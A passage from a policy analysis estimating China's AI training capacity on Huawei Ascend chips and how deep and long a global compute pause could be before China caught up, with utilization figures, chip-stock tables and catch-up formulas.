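MoE models have lower utilization. Huawei's first setup for the 718-billion-parameter Pangu Ultra MoE achieved 18.9% utilization on about 4,000 Ascend chips. After tuning the software, its engineers reached 30% on about 6,000 chips, or 1.46 million tokens per second. At that rate, training on as many tokens as the dense Pangu Ultra did would take about 105 days. Huawei presents the project as proof that Ascends can handle every stage of training. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that similar changes raised a smaller model's utilization by 35% in relative terms.

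In November 2026, China Telecom reported pretraining a 285-billion-parameter model in its Xing 4 series on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. It says it trained a smaller, 29-billion-parameter model in the series entirely on Ascends. VietTimes' *Trung Quốc huấn luyện mô hình AI 285 tỷ tham số*, which relays the South China Morning Post, says the larger model was also trained entirely on Ascends, but China Telecom's clearest statement about that model is about pretraining.

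The larger Xing 4 model has twice as many parameters as Pangu Ultra but uses only 17 billion of them for each token. China Telecom would have had to train it on about 105 trillion tokens to use as much compute as Huawei used for Pangu Ultra. The newer run may therefore have used less compute, despite its better chips. China Telecom says it is now training models with around a trillion parameters on Ascend chips.

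The evidence on Zhipu, another leading Chinese AI company, is thinner. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) includes Zhipu's GLM-Image and Meituan's LongCat-2.0-Preview among five models linked to local chips. GLM-Image is an image model, so it is weak evidence that Zhipu could train its largest language models on those chips. Global Times says that Zhipu has trained "specific models" on Huawei chips. According to VietTimes, Alibaba says it is using its own T-Head chips to train its next models and expects most later ones to rely entirely on domestic chips.

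| Model | Parameters | Ascends | Utilization | What ran on Ascends | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | 135 billion, dense | 8,192 | 52% | Pretraining and reinforcement learning | Huawei |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | 718 billion | About 6,000 | 30% | All stages | Huawei |
| Xing 4, larger model | 285 billion | 8,192 | – | Pretraining | China Telecom |
| Xing 4, smaller model | 29 billion | – | – | All training | China Telecom |
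| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | About 1,000 | 34% | Later training by another team | Shenzhen institute and city government |

Everyone in the last column has a reason to make Ascends look good, and companies rarely publish their failed runs. But the basic claim that these models exist and ran on Ascends is fairly credible, because several organizations have published detailed engineering accounts.

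### DeepSeek's R2 and V4

One failure that became public was DeepSeek's attempt to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 reasoning model, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

Huawei's engineers, who trained Pangu successfully, chose a model design to suit the chip. China Telecom did the same when it gave its larger model 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, which made training about 10% faster. A company that starts with a design and software built for Nvidia has a harder job.

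The headlines about DeepSeek V4 and Huawei mostly concern work done after DeepSeek had trained the model. DeepSeek has released code for inference with its models on Huawei's Ascend chips. In *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, James (2026) reports the Shenzhen government's claim that a cluster of 1,000 Ascends handled further training of V4-Pro. This appears to be the same project as SLAI T-Rex, which specialized the finished model for planning and scheduling problems. The T-Rex training included more text prediction and training on worked examples, but no reinforcement learning.

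None of this establishes which chips DeepSeek used to pretrain V4. Nvidia chips seem more likely, because DeepSeek returned to them for R2 and Epoch AI finds that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can. In *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, Feng (2026) likewise wrote in June that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were struggling with training.

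### Software

Developers program Ascends through CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. Huawei released CANN in 2018, and Epoch AI considers it years behind CUDA. A typical problem, according to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), is that the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for running models, is a separate codebase that only partly matches the CUDA version.

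*Intern Lumina U2* (2026) reports similar gaps for an image and language model trained entirely on Ascends. The team had to rebuild the code for MoE layers because the original used a routine written for GPUs, and it replaced an attention library that does not exist for Ascends. Such work is tedious, but a company has to do much of it only once.

Better software can also substitute for many additional chips. The Shenzhen team started with a public recipe for training V4-Pro that achieved 11.67% utilization. They raised this to 34.22% by changing how they divided the model, overlapping data transfers with arithmetic and merging small operations, which nearly tripled the useful work from the same hardware. They also used an AI agent to rewrite some of the slowest routines. If other Chinese companies can reuse these improvements, a pause that relied on Huawei's poor software would become less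 effective each year.

### Linking thousands of processors

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 spreads its 384 chips across 16 racks, and each chip can exchange data with any other at 400 gigabytes per second, even when all are communicating at once. Nvidia's comparable Blackwell system links only 72 chips, at 900 gigabytes per second each, and the speed drops to 100 gigabytes per second when they communicate with chips outside that group.

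The larger Atlas 950 system will link up to 8,192 processors. Huawei puts 64 in a rack, connects 16 racks into a group of 1,024, and joins eight groups through another layer of switches. Huawei advertises 1 terabyte per second per processor, but that figure is the rate at which a processor can send data into the network. Data going to a distant processor has to share the upper links with data from other processors.

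If half of the processors all sent data to the other half at full speed, the links between the two halves would need to carry 4,096 terabytes per second. If Huawei had built a tenth of that capacity, each processor would get 100 gigabytes per second, no better than an Nvidia chip communicating outside its rack. Huawei has not published the real capacity, so nobody outside the company can check how close this example is.

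Engineers can avoid much of the problem by keeping the heaviest traffic between neighboring chips. Pangu Ultra reached 52% utilization even though the links between its eight-chip servers carried only 25 gigabytes per second. MoE models put more load on the links. Before the Shenzhen team improved its setup, communication took 52% of the processors' recorded working time. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 19.1% utilization for a 505-billion-parameter MoE model on 384 Ascend 910Cs, with processors waiting for communication 31.4% of the time.

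Failures also become more frequent as a system grows. At the per-chip rate of interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run, a run on 100,000 H100s would stop every half hour. Matching its peak speed would take nearly 200,000 Ascend 950s, which would stop every 15 minutes. If the Ascend run lost three minutes to each stop, it would lose a fifth of its time. Huawei's systems also contain more optical connections that can fail. The Shenzhen team completed an 800-step run on 128 processors without a skipped step, but that run covered less than a billion tokens and is weak evidence of how reliable a frontier run would be.

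### Electricity

Ascend chips use more electricity than Nvidia chips for the same work, but China can probably supply it. A CloudMatrix 384 reportedly draws about 560 kilowatts, or 1.46 kilowatts for each of its 910C processors. A 910C has 0.79 of an H100's speed, so that is about 1.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Tom's Hardware's estimate for the H200s in Hong Kong works out to 1.25 kilowatts each, so the 910C needs about 50% more power for the same speed. If the 910C also achieved 30% utilization where an H100 achieved 40%, it would use about twice as much electricity for the same training run.

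Electricity is unlikely to limit Chinese training before chips do. A million H100-equivalents of 910Cs would draw about 2.3 gigawatts, allowing a quarter extra for cooling. Over a year, they would use 20 terawatt-hours, about 0.2% of the roughly 10,000 that China consumes. Even 15 million H100-equivalents, the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range for Huawei's 2030 output, would use only about 3%, and China's consumption has recently grown by more than that in a single year. Supplying several gigawatts to one site would still take planning.

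### How much of the peak speed?

For a large Ascend run, 25% utilization is a reasonable central estimate, with 15% and 40% as the extremes. Pangu Ultra reached 52%, but that is a poor guide because it is a dense model and most frontier models now use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design. The best results for MoE models are 30% on about 6,000 processors and 34% in the smaller Shenzhen project.

These figures probably leave out some of the time that a long run loses to restarts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the utilization of a model trained on Nvidia B300s as 21% in steady operation and 18% with the slow periods after restarts included. Reducing Huawei's 30% by the same proportion gives about 26%. A run on tens of thousands of processors would have more failures and more long-distance traffic, but its engineers would have better software than Huawei had in 2025.

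The low figure is for a run that starts near the 19% utilization Sun and colleagues achieved and then loses a fifth of its time to failures. To reach 40%, engineers would have to improve on the Shenzhen result at a much larger scale, or go back to a dense model and keep about three-quarters of Pangu Ultra's utilization.

The Beam figures also show that low utilization isn't unique to Huawei's chips. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes Nvidia's training software, lists memory, communication and inefficient computation as the main obstacles to training MoE models on Nvidia's chips too. But a B300 at 18% utilization does about twice as much useful arithmetic as a 910C at 25%.

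All of these percentages refer to peak speed at 16 bits. Training at 8 bits could make a 950 faster, but not a 910C.

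## How large a training run could China sustain outside a pause?

If the Chinese government gave one project a tenth of the country's unlocked compute at the end of 2026, the project could train a model with about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days. That is slightly more than the largest training run on public record. By the end of 2030, the same share would allow about 1.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP if Chinese memory production keeps running a year late, or two to three times that if it catches up. A Chinese company acting alone could manage about a fifth as much.

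The tenth is an assumption, and it matters more than any of the chip counts.

### From chips to FLOP

The size of a training run is

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

One H100-equivalent has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. At 35% utilization for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it does

(989 × 10<sup>12</sup>) × 0.35 × (8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 3.0 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP

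A utilization of 35% is optimistic for China. It is the top of the range that *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes for Chinese companies pretraining on Nvidia's H800. The middle of that range, 25%, is also the central estimate for a large Ascend run, and gives about 2.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. The table applies both rates to the chip counts from earlier sections, as if every chip were used in the same run.

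| Chips | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days at 35% | FLOP in 100 days at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascends made in 2026 with Chinese HBM | 120,000 | 3.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| All Ascends made in 2026 | 880,000 | 2.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Unlocked foreign chips, end of 2026 | 1.3 million | 3.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Ascends made in 2028 with Chinese HBM | 1 million | 3.0 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 2.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
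| Ascends made in 2030, optimistic case | 12–18 million | 3.6–5.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 2.6–3.8 × 10<sup>28</sup> |

The first row is the least certain. If CXMT is a year behind schedule, as the evidence from 2026 suggests, Chinese HBM supported only about 10,000 H100-equivalents that year. Those chips could perform about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022.

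### Adding up the stock

Chips from earlier years keep working, so China's stock is much larger than one year's output. Unit counts from Patel and colleagues put Ascend production at about 200,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 576,000 in 2025. Epoch AI estimates another 880,000 in 2026. The next table assumes that 5% of chips fail each year, starting the year after Huawei makes them.

Huawei's output after 2026 has two parts. The cases below hold processors with slow memory, like the 950PR, at 0.4 million H100-equivalents a year. Processors with Chinese HBM grow at different rates:

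- On schedule, they add 0.4 million H100-equivalents in 2027, 1 million in 2028 and 8 million in 2030, which is the middle of the range for a tenfold increase in HBM wafers.
- The optimistic case is the same until 2028 but reaches 15 million in 2030.
- In the late case, everything in the on-schedule case happens a year later.

For 2029, the first two cases assume steady percentage growth between 2028 and 2030.

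| End of year | Foreign chips (millions of H100-equivalents) | Ascends, late (that year's output) | Ascends, on schedule | Ascends, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 | 1.5 (0.8) | 1.6 (0.9) | 1.6 (0.9) |
| 2027 | 1.2 | 1.9 (0.5) | 2.3 (0.8) | 2.3 (0.8) |
| 2028 | 1.2 | 2.6 (0.8) | 3.6 (1.4) | 3.6 (1.4) |
| 2029 | 1.1 | 3.9 (1.4) | 6.6 (3.2) | 7.7 (4.3) |
| 2030 | 1.1 | 6.9 (3.2) | 14.7 (8.4) | 22.7 (15.4) |

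Output dips in 2027 because Huawei runs out of foreign memory before Chinese factories can replace it. Foreign chips are nearly half of the total at the end of 2026 but about an eighth by 2030 in the late case.

The late case seems the best guide. It fits CXMT's record so far, and the 2030 output it projects is close to what CXMT could support with its current memory capacity. A ban on new chipmaking machines would therefore not lower that output much, although losing servicing for existing machines could.

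The starting point agrees reasonably well with other counts. The same method gives China about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips amount to 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. ChinaTalk counts 1.8 million, excluding chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The table leaves out the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which would raise the 2026 total by about a fifth. It also leaves out processors from Cambricon, T-Head and Huawei's other Chinese rivals. Their combined output is at least a quarter of Huawei's, but these processors would probably be most useful for serving users.

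### Serving users and running experiments

AI companies need many of their chips to run finished models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and R&D in 2025. China may devote an even smaller share to training. ChinaTalk estimates Chinese demand at about 431,000 H100-equivalents installed for inference and only 128,000 dedicated to training.

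That training estimate corresponds to 298 million H100-equivalent hours a year for the whole country. At 25% utilization, that is about 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so all of China's training in a year would use about half as much compute as training Grok 4 did. But the estimate is rough and looks dated. It starts from DeepSeek's V3, which took 2.8 million hours on H800s, and a more recent Chinese run, Meituan's LongCat 2.0, probably took about three times as much compute.

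Even within R&D, the final training run uses only part of the compute. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on R&D compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai (the international name of Zhipu) and 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

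These are shares of a year's spending, but a final run lasts only part of the year. If OpenAI had put its 9.6% into a single 100-day run, that run would have occupied about 35% of its R&D chips while it lasted (9.6% × 365 / 100). The final run's share of computation is probably somewhat higher than its share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

A company that copies others might need fewer experiments, because it can read what worked, study the leading models' behavior or train on their output. Denain and Wu found mixed evidence for this effect. MiniMax's share was higher than OpenAI's, but it falls to about 12% without MiniMax's video models, and Z.ai's share was about the same as OpenAI's. During a pause, China could learn from the members' last published models, but would have to do more of its own experiments once it passed them.

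### How widely China spreads its chips

No Chinese company appears to have close to a tenth of the country's compute in one training cluster. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, examined a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that his company's allocation was about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. If these are Ascend 950s, they equal about 8,000 H100s.

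Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained LongCat 2.0 on a much larger cluster of more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. It did not name the maker, but it said each chip had less memory than an H800, which rules out the 910C and the 950. Cunningham infers that the chips were probably 910Bs or similar, which would make the whole cluster equivalent to fewer than 20,000 H100s, or about 1% of China's unlocked stock at the start of 2026.

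Huawei's own data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is larger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite photographs of buildings and cooling equipment to estimate that it contains 910Bs and 910Cs equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The world's largest AI data center was about that size in August 2024, according to Epoch AI's records. The size of the largest has doubled every seven months since, and Epoch AI now estimates that Horinger has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. If Huawei used all of Horinger for one run at 25% utilization, it could do about 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days.

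The government's building program has spread chips out. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 60 "intelligent computing" centers and 14 national supercomputing centers in 2023, under a national plan to move computing to the western provinces. Asia Times counts 230 AI clusters in China, 46% of the world's, but credits them with less total compute than India has. That compute total is hard to believe, since it is about a quarter of the figure in the Chinese government speech mentioned earlier. Still, China has nearly half of the world's clusters and a small share of its chips, so many of its clusters must be small.

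The Chinese government already influences who gets foundry capacity and approves each purchase of H200s, so it could concentrate new chips at one site. Concentrating existing chips would take longer. A tenth of China's stock at the end of 2026 is about 280,000 H100-equivalents, or three and a half times what Horinger holds. Engineers could move the servers there in weeks, but they would need powered space to run them, and Epoch AI finds that Horinger's buildings took about two years from the start of construction to full operation. If China started building only when the pause began, it would have to link existing sites or wait for the new buildings.

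### Could several sites train one model?

Suppose two sites, each with 140,000 H100-equivalents, together train one model the size of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. In every training step, each site processes half of the text and computes a correction to every parameter. The sites must then exchange their corrections, which take up about 5.6 terabytes in each direction at two bytes per parameter.

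The arithmetic for a step of 100 million tokens would take about 0.9 seconds at 25% utilization. To keep up, the link would have to carry about 50 terabits a second each way. That is a lot for a link between data centers, but several pairs of dedicated optical fibers could carry it. The sites could also exchange corrections only every tenth step, which would cut the traffic by 90% but might make the model learn less from each token.

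So a government could buy enough bandwidth, but reliability is harder to achieve because a fault at one site soon holds up the other. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article by Introl, which sells data-center services, repeats a claim that a Chinese network linking 40 cities reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. Without a large training run to support it, the claim is weak evidence of how well a frontier model would train across those cities.

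Mixing chips from different Chinese makers is another problem. Cunningham explains that they use different software, communication systems and number formats, and that there is little public evidence of anyone training one model across several brands. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also cites high defect rates, and concludes that large-scale training on domestic chips is much more difficult but not impossible. A government could avoid most mixing by building the cluster from one type of processor. The 280,000 H100-equivalents would take about a third of the 910Cs Huawei made in 2025 and 2026.

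A single cluster of nearly this size exists so far only as a Huawei product announcement. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025), it would join 64 of the company's 8,192-processor systems and reach 524 exaflops at 8-bit precision, equal to about 265,000 H100s. But it would need 524,000 Ascend 950DTs, and Epoch AI expected Huawei to make only 320,000 in 2026.

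### The share available to one run

The next table gives three shares based on this evidence. "One company" is a leading Chinese developer that behaves roughly as companies do now. "State project" is a serious national effort that leaves most AI services running. "Emergency" is a case in which the government takes nearly every chip it can find and accepts the disruption.

| Share of chips | One company | State project | Emergency |
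|---|---|---|---|
| Installed and working | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Under the project's control | 15% | 50% | 85% |
| Not needed to serve users | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| In the main run, not in experiments | 35% | 50% | 70% |
| Of a suitable type, at a site that can join | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| **All of these together** | **2%** | **10%** | **30%** |

The 80% in the first row is close to the 76% rack occupancy reported for the Horinger area. The 15% assumes that China's five largest AI companies split three-quarters of the chips equally. It is probably generous, since the final 2% is twice the share that Meituan seems to have used. The company's last entry is 100% because the figure above it is based on OpenAI's spending, which already reflects whatever trouble OpenAI had linking its chips.

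The other two columns are judgments. A state project could free more chips from serving users because H20s, 950PRs and chips from the smaller brands could do much of that work. It would also avoid some of the experiments that rival companies now duplicate. It is much harder to say how many owners would hand over their chips, and how quickly.

Applying these shares gives the largest run China could complete in 100 days at 25% utilization. The results are in units of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so Grok 4's training run would be about 5.

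| Chips held at end of | One company, late | State project, late | Emergency, late | State project, on schedule | State project, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 18 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 2027 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 20 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 2028 | 1.6 | 8.2 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| 2029 | 2.1 | 11 | 32 | 17 | 19 |
| 2030 | 3.4 | 17 | 51 | 34 | 51 |

In the late case, the largest possible run grows by less than 40% between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. Until then, China could gain much more from concentrating the chips it has than from making new ones.

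### Compared with past training runs

Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. In February 2025, Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), became the first model in Epoch AI's records to pass 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Its successor, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and in mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run.

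Estimates of training compute exist for a few Chinese models from 2026. For LongCat 2.0, Cunningham multiplies an average of 48 billion active parameters by 35 trillion training tokens and by six operations per parameter per token, which gives 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is slightly less than Huawei used for Pangu Ultra in 2025, even though LongCat 2.0 was trained on far more chips. He estimates about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for Kimi K3, but he assumes it was trained on as much text as LongCat 2.0 because its developer, Moonshot, has not disclosed the amount. The estimate would double if Kimi K3 was trained on twice as much text.

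The last two columns show how long each run would take with the chips available at the end of 2026 in the late case. One company would have 56,000 H100-equivalents, and a state project would have 280,000.

| Model | Estimated FLOP | Days, one company | Days, state project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 17 | 3 |
| Grok-3 (2025) | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Over 84 | Over 17 |
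| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 418 | 84 |
| LongCat 2.0 (2026) | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 8 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 20 | 4 |

Using his own model, Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pretrain Kimi K3 in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on utilization and failures. This is close to the 45 days that the formula above gives at 25% utilization. He thinks 50,000 to 100,000 such chips, available for much of a year, could support the whole development program, including experiments.

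No public estimate of training compute seems to exist for the leading American models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and extending that trend from Grok 4 would put the largest run at the end of 2026 near 5 × 10<sup>27</sup>. That may be too high. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that the big companies have been putting a lot of their compute into experiments to learn which training methods work before committing to a long and expensive run. Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and some people suspect that it lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements.

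American training capacity is easier to estimate. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute at 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. If half went to R&D and 35% of that half went to a single run, the run could have used about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A Chinese state project would therefore match what one American company could do a year earlier in the normal course of business. The five leading American developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, more than twice China's unlocked stock at the end of 2026.

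### Which assumption matters most

The last table starts from the late case, in which a state project at the end of 2030 could do 17 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Low to high | Result (10<sup>26</sup> FLOP) | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the stock on one run | 2% to 30% | 3.4 to 51 | 15 |
| Ascend production | Two years late to optimistic | 11 to 51 | 4.5 |
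| Length of the run | 60 to 200 days | 10 to 34 | 3.3 |
| Utilization | 15% to 40% | 10 to 27 | 2.7 |
| Foreign chips still working | 0.4 to 3 million | 16 to 21 | 1.4 |
| Failures each year | 9% to 2% | 16 to 18 | 1.1 |

The share of chips used for one run affects the result far more than any other factor. The ranking of the other factors changes for a run at the end of 2026. Production hardly matters then because most of the Ascend chips already exist, while the uncertainty about smuggled chips changes the result by a factor of about two.

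Production could still exceed estimates. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* tested assumptions it called very aggressive: 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. The first figure turned out to be about right. If the other two were also right, and the chips were as fast on average as those of 2026, China would have about 5.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 instead of 3.2 million. That would make the largest possible run 70% larger, much less than the fivefold difference between a run by one company and a run by a state project.

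A longer run is the easiest way to get more FLOP, since it needs no more chips. But it commits the developer to the methods it had at the start and prevents the best chips from being used for other work.

Members of a pause could watch for some ways of concentrating compute. At Horinger's ratio of power to compute, a single site with 280,000 H100-equivalents would need almost 600 megawatts for its computers alone, and satellite images can show its cooling towers being built. A project that linked existing data centers would be much harder to spot.

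## How deep and how long could a pause be before China caught up?

If a pause began at the end of 2026, the members could switch off about 94% of their AI compute before China had more chips running than they did. China would then probably need between six months and two years to match the best model that existed when the pause began. The 94% estimate is based on chip counts and is probably right to within a few percentage points. The time estimate is much less certain, because it depends on how fast Chinese researchers could improve their methods on their own.

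### When China would have more chips running

Suppose the members own M H100-equivalents, China owns C, and the members switch off a share d of theirs. The members keep M × (1 − d) running, which equals China's compute when

d = 1 − C/M

By a quick estimate, Nvidia's output in 2026 could be cut by 96% before it fell to Huawei's, since Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are 3.8% of Nvidia's 23 million. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 120,000, and the cut could reach 99.5%. A 96% cut is within the 90–99% range that Buterin proposed, and 99.5% is just above it.

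But a pause would stop chips from every year and every supplier, so the comparison should cover everything each side owns. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which puts that total near 20 million. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of those were new that year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chip companies would add about 33 million in 2026, for a total of about 53 million. Nvidia supplies most of the increase, but Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled its shipments from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

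China's unlocked stock is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and everyone else has 50 million. The table assumes every other country joins the pause.

| What the comparison covers | China (millions) | Members (millions) | Cut that leaves them equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 output, Huawei with Chinese HBM only, and Nvidia | 0.12 | 23 | 99.5% |
| 2026 output, all of Huawei's and Nvidia's | 0.88 | 23 | 96% |
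| All chips, end of 2025 | 1.9 | 18 | 90% |
| All chips, end of 2026, central | 2.8 | 50 | 94% |
| All chips, end of 2026, low and high counts for China | 2.1–4.8 | 48–51 | 90–96% |
| All chips, end of 2028, Chinese memory a year late | 3.8 | About 200 | 98% |

The count for 2025 agrees fairly well with other estimates. Epoch AI's chip-owners page put Chinese companies' share of the world's compute at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its figures later that April, and its median estimate of 660,000 would raise the share to between 8% and 9%. About 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, including chips China made itself, according to a separate estimate from customs records in Epoch AI's collection on the geopolitics of AI. With 10% in China and 90% elsewhere, the limit is 89%.

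The figure for the member countries could be wrong by more than the figure for China. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a range of about 1.5-fold in either direction, which would put the 94% limit between 92% and 96%. It also counts chips when suppliers deliver them, and installing them can take weeks or months, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Sales are growing so fast that chips from the last quarter of 2026 would make up about a fifth of the world's stock. If none of those were running yet in the member countries, the limit would be about 93%.

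Members could physically cut deeper than 94%, but at 99% they would have half a million H100-equivalents running, and China would have more than five times as many. At 90%, members would still have nearly twice as many as China. To keep at least as much compute as China, members would therefore have to stay in the lower half of Buterin's range.

Buterin's target, though, is for the whole world's compute, and the pause would fall slightly short of it if the members kept as much compute running as China. The members and China would then have 5.6 million H100-equivalents between them, and the world total would fall by 89%. If the members switched off everything, it would fall by 95%.

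A pause that started later could be deeper. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's annual output to approach 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. If Nvidia makes about 50 million in 2027, the members would have some 200 million by the end of 2028, even without counting new chips from Google. China would have fewer than 5 million unless it imported or smuggled many more. The limit on the pause's depth would fall during the pause, because Huawei would keep adding to China's stock while the members' stock stayed the same. For a pause that began at the end of 2026, the limit would fall from 94% to 92% after two years.

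China would also have a much larger training project than the members if both had the same total compute but the members' companies kept theirs separate. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025. If it grew fourfold again in 2026, OpenAI would have nearly 7 million H100-equivalents, and a 94% cut would leave it with about 400,000. It could use about 70,000 of those at once if it gave a final training run its usual share. A Chinese state project with a tenth of the country's chips would have 280,000. The members would have to pool their chips to match that, and they would have little reason to do so if the pause was meant to stop training.

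### How long China would need

Let R be the FLOP used to train the members' best model before the pause, and B the largest run China can afford. Let g be algorithmic progress, the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for the same capability each year. After t years, a run of B FLOP does as well as a run of B × g<sup>t</sup> would have done at the start. China matches the members' model when B × g<sup>t</sup> = R, which gives

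t = ln(R/B) / ln g

For R, the table uses the 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP that the growth trend from Grok 4 suggests.

| China's largest run | B (FLOP) | R/B | Years at g = 3 | Years at g = 6 | Years at g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 42 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| All 2026 Ascends with Chinese HBM, at 35% utilization | 3.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 14 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.95 |
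| State project | 6.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 8 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Emergency | 1.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If no American model has used much more compute than Grok 4, these times are far too long. R would then be about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A state project could reach that immediately, and a single company would need 1.3 years at g = 3.

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which compared language models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The paper's range of five to fourteen months corresponds to a g between 1.8 and 5.3. A state project would need 3.6 years at the slow end and 1.3 at the fast end. The paper measured how well models predict text, so it leaves out most of the progress in reinforcement learning and other later stages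 of training. A sixfold rate is a reasonable allowance for those stages, but it is a guess.

Buterin's five-year lag between supercomputers and laptops implies a rate close to the highest in the table. If the supercomputer is a cluster of 100,000 H100s and the laptop has a tenth of an H100's speed, the laptop is a million times slower. Closing that gap in five years takes a 16-fold improvement each year. Some of that improvement would come from faster laptops, and running a model on a laptop is much easier than training one there, so 16 is probably too high for training methods alone.

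There is also some evidence for a lower bound on how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2022. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025. That is a fivefold saving in about two and a half years, or 1.9-fold a year, and the true rate must have been higher because R1 was clearly better than the original GPT-4.

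Epoch AI finds that the price of using AI has fallen much faster, by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year for a fixed level of performance, depending on the level. Those declines partly reflect cheaper chips, lower profit margins and small models trained using large ones, so they can't be used as estimates of g.

Two corrections to the formula roughly cancel out. China would add chips during the pause, which would let a state project grow its run by about 17% a year until 2028. That shortens the wait at g = 3 from 1.9 years to 1.7. But the run itself takes 100 days, which brings the total back to about two years. If Chinese methods started some months behind American ones, the total would grow by that many months.

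Starting the pause later would give the members more time. If frontier training compute kept growing about fivefold a year, each year of delay would multiply R/B by more than four and add about 1.3 years to the possible length of the pause at g = 3. A pause that began at the end of 2028 could then last four or five years before a state project caught up. But much more capable models would already exist by then, so the pause would do less to avoid the risks they pose.

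### The present lag is shorter than the formula suggests

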